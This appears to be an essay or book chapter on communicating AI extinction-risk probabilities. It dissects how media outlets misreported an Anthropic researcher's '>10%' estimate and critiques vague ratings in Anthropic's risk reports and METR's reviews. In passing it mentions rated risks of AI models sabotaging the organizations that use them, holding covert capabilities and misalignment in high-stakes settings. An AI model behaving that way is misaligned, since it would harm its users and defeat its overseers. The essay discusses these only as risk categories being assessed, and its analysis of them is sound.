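On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, and posted his reasons on X. He wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", but gave no probability. Hours later Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds* quotes both men.

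Other outlets soon changed almost every part of this estimate. The headline of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, gave the wrong person and deadline, although the summary below it has both right. L'Express, a French-language newspaper in Canada, also credited Coxon and changed "more than 10 percent" to 10 percent. The Irish Times attributed the forecast to a "whistleblower" at Anthropic and moved the deadline to 2030. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quoted Hubinger word for word, but a few lines later restated his figure as the chance that AI will destroy humanity by 2030.

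The earlier deadline makes the forecast much more extreme. A 10 percent chance over ten years, spread evenly, is a 3.4 percent chance by the end of 2029. A 10 percent chance by the end of 2029, with the same yearly risk afterward, would be about 27 percent over the ten years.

The mistake was easy to make because Hubinger gave no date, and his phrase "within the next decade" looks a lot like Coxon's "by the end of the decade". He also began by agreeing with Coxon, so readers had two deadlines and only one probability. Gamereactor's Norwegian article *Kunstig intelligens «kan drepe oss alle innen utgangen av tiåret»* reported that AI developers believe AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade and that one of them puts the probability above 10 percent. Both statements are true, but together they suggest that someone gave a probability above 10 percent for the end of the decade, which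 nobody did.

### Event, deadline and conditions

A date such as "by September 2036" would have been harder to confuse with Coxon's deadline. It would also have made clear whether "the next decade" meant the next ten years or the 2030s.

The event needs to be stated with the same care. In Hubinger's post, the number applies to "it", which refers to the previous sentence about what AI "could" do. The CBS News headline *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) combines the number with "could". Read literally, the headline gives the chance that AI becomes able to kill everyone, which is higher than the chance that it does. If AI had a 10 percent chance of gaining that ability and then a 10 percent chance of using it, the probability of extinction would be 1 percent. Hubinger almost certainly meant the chance that AI does kill everyone, and "will" instead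 of "could" would have made that clear.

The conditions attached to a probability estimate are the easiest part to lose. In a follow-up post, Hubinger described the risk from current models as "low" and said he was worried about superintelligence produced by AI systems that improve themselves. Coxon made the same distinction on CNN, according to International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. Anyone who saw only Hubinger's first post could have thought the 10 percent referred to current models.

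Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, reported a 10 percent chance "without proper safeguards", a condition that wasn't in the post and that changes the claim. If the risk were 10 percent without safeguards and zero with them, someone who thought good safeguards had a 50 percent chance of arriving in time would put the overall risk at 5 percent.

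Someone who shares Hubinger's view could write, "I think there is at least a 10 percent chance that AI will kill every human by the end of 2036, after allowing for the chance that nobody builds superintelligence by then." A bad way to state this belief is "There is a 10 percent chance of AI doom."

### A number or a range beside the word

"Could" fits any probability above zero, so Coxon's sentence would be true of people who put the chance at 1 in a million and of people who put it at 50 percent. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) describes the researchers as acknowledging a "non-zero chance", which omits the one piece of information Hubinger had added. Shendruk's list of well-known people's estimates gives ">0%" for Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which has the same problem.

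Hubinger's ">10%" is far better, but it has no upper bound, so it fits 11 percent and 90 percent equally well. The Irish Times closed by reassuring readers that the odds on humans still existing by 2030 are "almost 90 per cent", which treats Hubinger's lower bound as his estimate.

Readers understand likelihood words very differently, so a writer who wants to keep such a word should put a number next to it. "There is a remote chance that AI will cause a global catastrophe by 2050" becomes "There is a remote chance (about 2 percent, and probably between 0.5 and 5) that AI will cause a global catastrophe by 2050." The range also helps readers see that they shouldn't make much of the difference between 2 and 3 percent.

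### Whose estimate it is

Hubinger used "we" for the belief that AI could kill everyone, then "I personally" in the next sentence for the probability. Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* correctly reported that Anthropic had not officially assigned a 10 percent probability to extinction. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher who joined the discussion, began with a note in brackets saying that he was writing in a personal capacity and not for his employer. LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026) reproduced the note.

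How far a reader should trust a probability depends partly on its source. A personal judgment reflects one person's evidence and temperament. A survey median has half the answers at or above it and half at or below, so "experts believe there is a 5 percent chance" can describe a group in which hardly anyone believes 5 percent. "The model puts the risk at 6 percent" is worse, because "model" can mean a set of equations or a chatbot. A better sentence is "The median forecast of four AI systems, each asked separately, was 6 percent by 2050."

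### What it rests on and what would change it

Hubinger explained his estimate by writing that Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to get one, and that AI self-improvement is arriving faster than the company had expected. A reader can guess that a convincing plan would lower his number. These reasons don't explain why he put the number above 10 percent rather than at 2 or 50, which would probably be impossible in a short post.

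A person whose number is mostly intuition can say so. Scribner reports that Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI research, gave an estimate of 10 to 20 percent in August 2026 and told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". The admission makes the figure more useful, because listeners then know not to look for a hidden calculation.

When people say what would change their estimate, others have something to check before the deadline. For example, someone might say, "The 3 percent is a judgment based mainly on expert surveys, and I would halve it if researchers found a reliable test for whether an AI system is hiding its goals." Listeners then know which research results to watch for. If the speaker said only, "As someone who works in AI, I estimate 3 percent," listeners could only decide whether to trust the speaker.

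### The action, stated separately

Forlini (2026) complained in the headline of *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all* that Coxon had not answered the most essential question: what people are supposed to do about it. This is slightly unfair, because Coxon had raised the possibility of a temporary ban on improving AI models' capabilities. But he said only that preventing a global race "may require" a ban, which isn't a clear recommendation, and most readers couldn't have carried it out anyway. A recommendation needs to include who should act as well as what they should do.

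When readers are given a frightening number without a recommendation, they decide for themselves what to do about it. The Irish Times joked that there is no point in paying into a pension if everyone has a more than 10 percent chance of dying by the next World Cup. Someone who believed that figure would still have a nearly 90 percent chance of needing the pension, and skipping the payments would not reduce the risk.

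Under the break-even rule, whether an action is worth taking depends on its cost and how much it would help, as well as on the probability of the risk, so a recommendation belongs in its own sentence with its own reason. If someone says "The risk is 3 percent, so we have to stop building AI," a listener who doubts the conclusion can't tell which part to dispute. A better version is "I think the risk is about 3 percent. I also think governments should pay for independent tests of new models, which would be worth the cost even if the risk were 0.5 percent." Someone who puts the risk at 1 percent can reject that estimate and still accept the recommendation.

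### Rounding to zero and inflating

Someone who thinks AI has a 3 percent chance of causing a global catastrophe may be tempted to say "it won't happen" to sound sensible, or "there's a real chance we all die" to get attention. Either statement can change which precautions look worthwhile. In the previous section's invented example, monitoring and safety research broke even at a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe, and a long halt to AI development broke even at 10 percent. A person who believes 3 percent should therefore support the research but not the halt. Rounding down to zero would lead them to drop the research, and inflating the figure to 30 percent would have them argue for a halt that their own estimate doesn't justify.

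Inflating a probability because the harm would be severe also counts the severity twice, once in the probability and again when listeners multiply the probability by the harm. Once listeners suspect that worried people exaggerate their estimates tenfold, they will discount honest estimates by the same factor.

Coxon accused people in the industry of the first mistake, writing that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. An executive who puts the risk at 3 percent and tells a reporter "I'm confident we'll be fine" is not exactly lying, since a 97 percent chance of being fine justifies a fair amount of confidence. A better statement would be "I think we'll most likely be fine, but I put the chance of a global catastrophe by 2050 at about 3 percent, and I don't consider that small."

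### Other people's figures

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the risk from AI at 10 to 25 percent. Scribner describes this as the chance of "a catastrophic outcome", while Shendruk includes it in a table of p(doom) figures after defining p(doom) as the probability that AI causes human extinction. A catastrophic outcome could leave most people alive, so a reader who compares Amodei's figure with Hubinger's may be comparing different events. Neither article gives a time frame for Amodei's estimate.

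Scribner's article also puts a chart of the Delphi study's estimates under the heading "So how would AI kill us all, exactly?" The highest estimate is 21.5 percent, for dangerous AI capabilities. The study counted harms far smaller than extinction as catastrophic, but a reader who sees that heading could easily take the figure for a 21.5 percent chance of extinction.

A writer could replace "Experts put AI doom at 21.5 percent" with "Experts in a 2025 study gave a 21.5 percent chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause catastrophic harm by 2030, such as a million deaths or 100 billion dollars in losses, if nobody added further safeguards." The second version is clumsy, but each detail it adds is one that people repeating the claim could otherwise get wrong. If there isn't room to define the outcome, it is better to leave out the number.

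### "Very low" and "low" in company reports

Anthropic regularly publishes its assessment of whether its AI models could contribute to a catastrophe. Its February 2026 *Risk Report* rates four risks in its summary table.

| Risk | Rating, February 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI models sabotaging the organizations that use them | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research and development | Very low |
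| Chemical or biological weapons of known kinds | Very low but not negligible |
| New kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty |

The table has no probabilities beside the words. A footnote on sabotage contains a relative figure, an increase of 50 percent or more in the likelihood of a global catastrophe, but a reader can't turn that into a probability without the starting likelihood.

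The words do rank the risks, and "but not negligible" stops readers from treating a risk as zero. They are less useful for following a risk over time. In an earlier pilot report about its Claude Opus 4 model, Anthropic called the risk of sabotage "very low, but not completely negligible". By February, Anthropic had dropped "completely". That could mean Anthropic thought the risk had grown, or that the change was only stylistic.

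Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reports that in August the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings, its new name for roughly the same risk, from "very low" to "low". The size of the increase depends on what the words mean. In the studies that Mosteller and Youtz compiled, adding "very" roughly halved a small probability, so dropping it might mean that the risk had doubled, but the risk might also have gone up tenfold.

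The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes Anthropic as saying that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", and explains that the company raised "the number" to reflect uncertainty. The rating contained no number, so it is hard to see how the uncertainty changed it. The model-error formula shows how doubt about an argument can raise a probability. Suppose an argument puts a risk at 0.1 percent, and the risk would be 5 percent if the argument were wrong. With a 5 percent chance that it is wrong, the total is about 0.35 percent. If that chance rises to 20 percent, the total is about 1.1 percent, although the argument's estimate is still 0.1 percent. If a company published the argument's estimate separately from the chance that the argument is wrong, readers could see that only the company's confidence in the argument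 had changed.

"Low" can also describe either a probability or an expected loss. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August states in its section headings that models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities and that "expected harm" from known misalignment is "low". A 1 in a million chance of killing all 8 billion people and the certain death of 8,000 have the same expected number of deaths, so a reader can't infer from a low expected harm how likely any particular harm is.

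The August report combines such ratings in a formula. According to *making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a reader's guide to the report, the risk from each type of misalignment is the product of three terms. For the type that Anthropic has already observed, the guide lists the terms as high, low and low. If "high" is close to 1 and each "low" is 0.1, the product is about 0.01. If each "low" is 0.01, the product is about 0.0001, a hundred times smaller. The formula has an advantage over a single word because it shows which assumptions matter, but readers can't calculate the risk without numbers for the terms.

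Exact figures would suggest more precision than these judgments have, but wide ranges would be a fair compromise. If Anthropic defined "low" as, for example, 0.1 to 1 percent per year, readers wouldn't mistake the range for a measurement, and they could tell whether a change from "very low" to "low" was worth worrying about.

These ratings and Hubinger's 10 percent are about different events, so they don't contradict each other. The August report covers the models Anthropic had by July 15, 2026, while Hubinger was forecasting what much more capable systems might do over ten years.

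### METR's agreement with a conclusion and not its evidence

In May 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed the February report's section on automated research. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was "very low" but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish this.

Much of that evidence came from a survey of how people at Anthropic used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". Based on the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model and the fact that no one had publicly reported the model automating research in an important field.

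METR agreed with Anthropic's "very low" rating but found the evidence in the report inadequate. A reader told only about the agreement would wrongly think the report was sound, and one told only about the evidence might wrongly think the risk was high. As with the particle colliders, a flawed argument for safety isn't evidence of danger. METR could accept the rating and still correct the reasoning because Anthropic had published both.

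In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Both can be true because an early warning is meant to go off while the risk is still low; the asteroid network's threshold was only 1 percent.

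METR also tells readers what evidence its reviews use. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work for METR as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal report. They add that Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions. Readers can therefore give this review less weight than METR's November review, for which Anthropic shared a good deal of other private data.

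### Whether to publish a personal number

The best argument for publishing a number is that people already make claims that imply one. Marks wrote that at AI developers, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Nobody outside the companies can check that, or tell whether "more concerned" means 2 percent or 40. Coxon's claim that people are more frightened in private is equally hard to test. If senior researchers published yearly estimates for a specified event by a specified date, outsiders could compare them with estimates from junior colleagues and forecasters, and with the senior researchers' own earlier ones.

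A number also lets critics say how much they disagree. If the claim is only that "AI could kill all humans," they can reply only that it probably won't. Someone who puts the risk of extinction by 2036 at 1 in 10,000 knows that they disagree with Hubinger by a factor of at least 1,000, and can ask which of his assumptions accounts for the difference.

Shendruk argues against stating a p(doom), which she calls "a hunch with a percent sign." When a well-known expert gives one, she argues, the number is backed by reputation rather than data. The percent sign and the expert's job title make it sound like a measurement that other people couldn't take. She also thinks the figures draw attention away from harm that AI is already doing.

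People can also use their number to show which side they are on. Shendruk's table is headed "Everyone who's anyone has a p(doom)". Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that a high number signals commitment to the cause, and a low one can likewise signal membership of the opposite camp. People who use their number this way have a reason not to change it when the evidence changes, which removes most of the benefit of publishing it. There may be commercial motives too. The computer scientist Wendy Hall told the BBC that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing" as Anthropic and OpenAI prepared to sell shares to the public, although Coxon had insisted that the fear was not a marketing stunt.

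Giving a range and saying that the figure is a judgment mostly fixes false precision. It is harder to stop people from choosing a figure to win approval. Anonymous surveys help because answers can't be traced to the people who gave them, but this also makes it impossible to hold people to their forecasts.

On balance, people who have publicly warned that AI could kill everyone, or publicly dismissed the idea, should give a number. They have already used their reputations to influence what others believe, and a vague claim is just as influential as a precise one but harder to refute. Someone who has read the surveys but has no special evidence does more good by quoting them, with their definitions, than by adding a personal estimate.

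### Rewriting a vague sentence

Suppose someone believes there is a 3 percent chance of a global catastrophe from AI by 2050 and writes, "AI catastrophe is unlikely, but we should take it seriously."

Many readers will take "unlikely" to mean about 20 percent. "Catastrophe" could mean anything from a stock market crash to extinction, and the statement gives no time frame. "Take it seriously" doesn't commit anyone to doing anything. The "but" is misleading because it implies that acting on an unlikely risk needs an excuse. A 3 percent risk is far above the break-even point for many cheap precautions.

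In one sentence, the writer could say:

> I think there is about a 3 percent chance that by the end of 2050 AI will cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. I also think governments should spend more now on monitoring AI and on safety research.

With room for a paragraph, they could add the rest:

> I think there is about a 3 percent chance that AI will cause a global catastrophe by the end of 2050, meaning one that kills more than 10 percent of the people alive within five years. I would not be surprised by anything from 1 to 8 percent. The estimate allows for both slow and rapid progress in AI. I reached it by judgment, starting from the 2 percent median among experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey and going a little higher because forecasters have often underestimated AI. I expect to raise it to about 8 percent if AI causes a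 disaster by 2031 that kills at least 50 people or does 100 billion dollars in damage, and to lower it to about 2 percent otherwise. I think governments should spend more on monitoring AI and on safety research, which I would support even at 1 percent. I would not support a long halt to AI development at 3 percent, but I would reconsider if my estimate rose above 10 percent.

The writer's two possible estimates for 2031, 8 percent after a disaster and 2 percent without one, should average 3 percent, their current estimate, when weighted by the chance of each outcome. The experts in the same survey implied about a 16 percent chance of such a disaster by then. If the writer accepts that, the average is 0.16 × 8 + 0.84 × 2, or just under 3 percent. If they had planned to stay at 3 percent without a disaster, the average would be 3.8 percent, and they should already be saying "about 4 percent".
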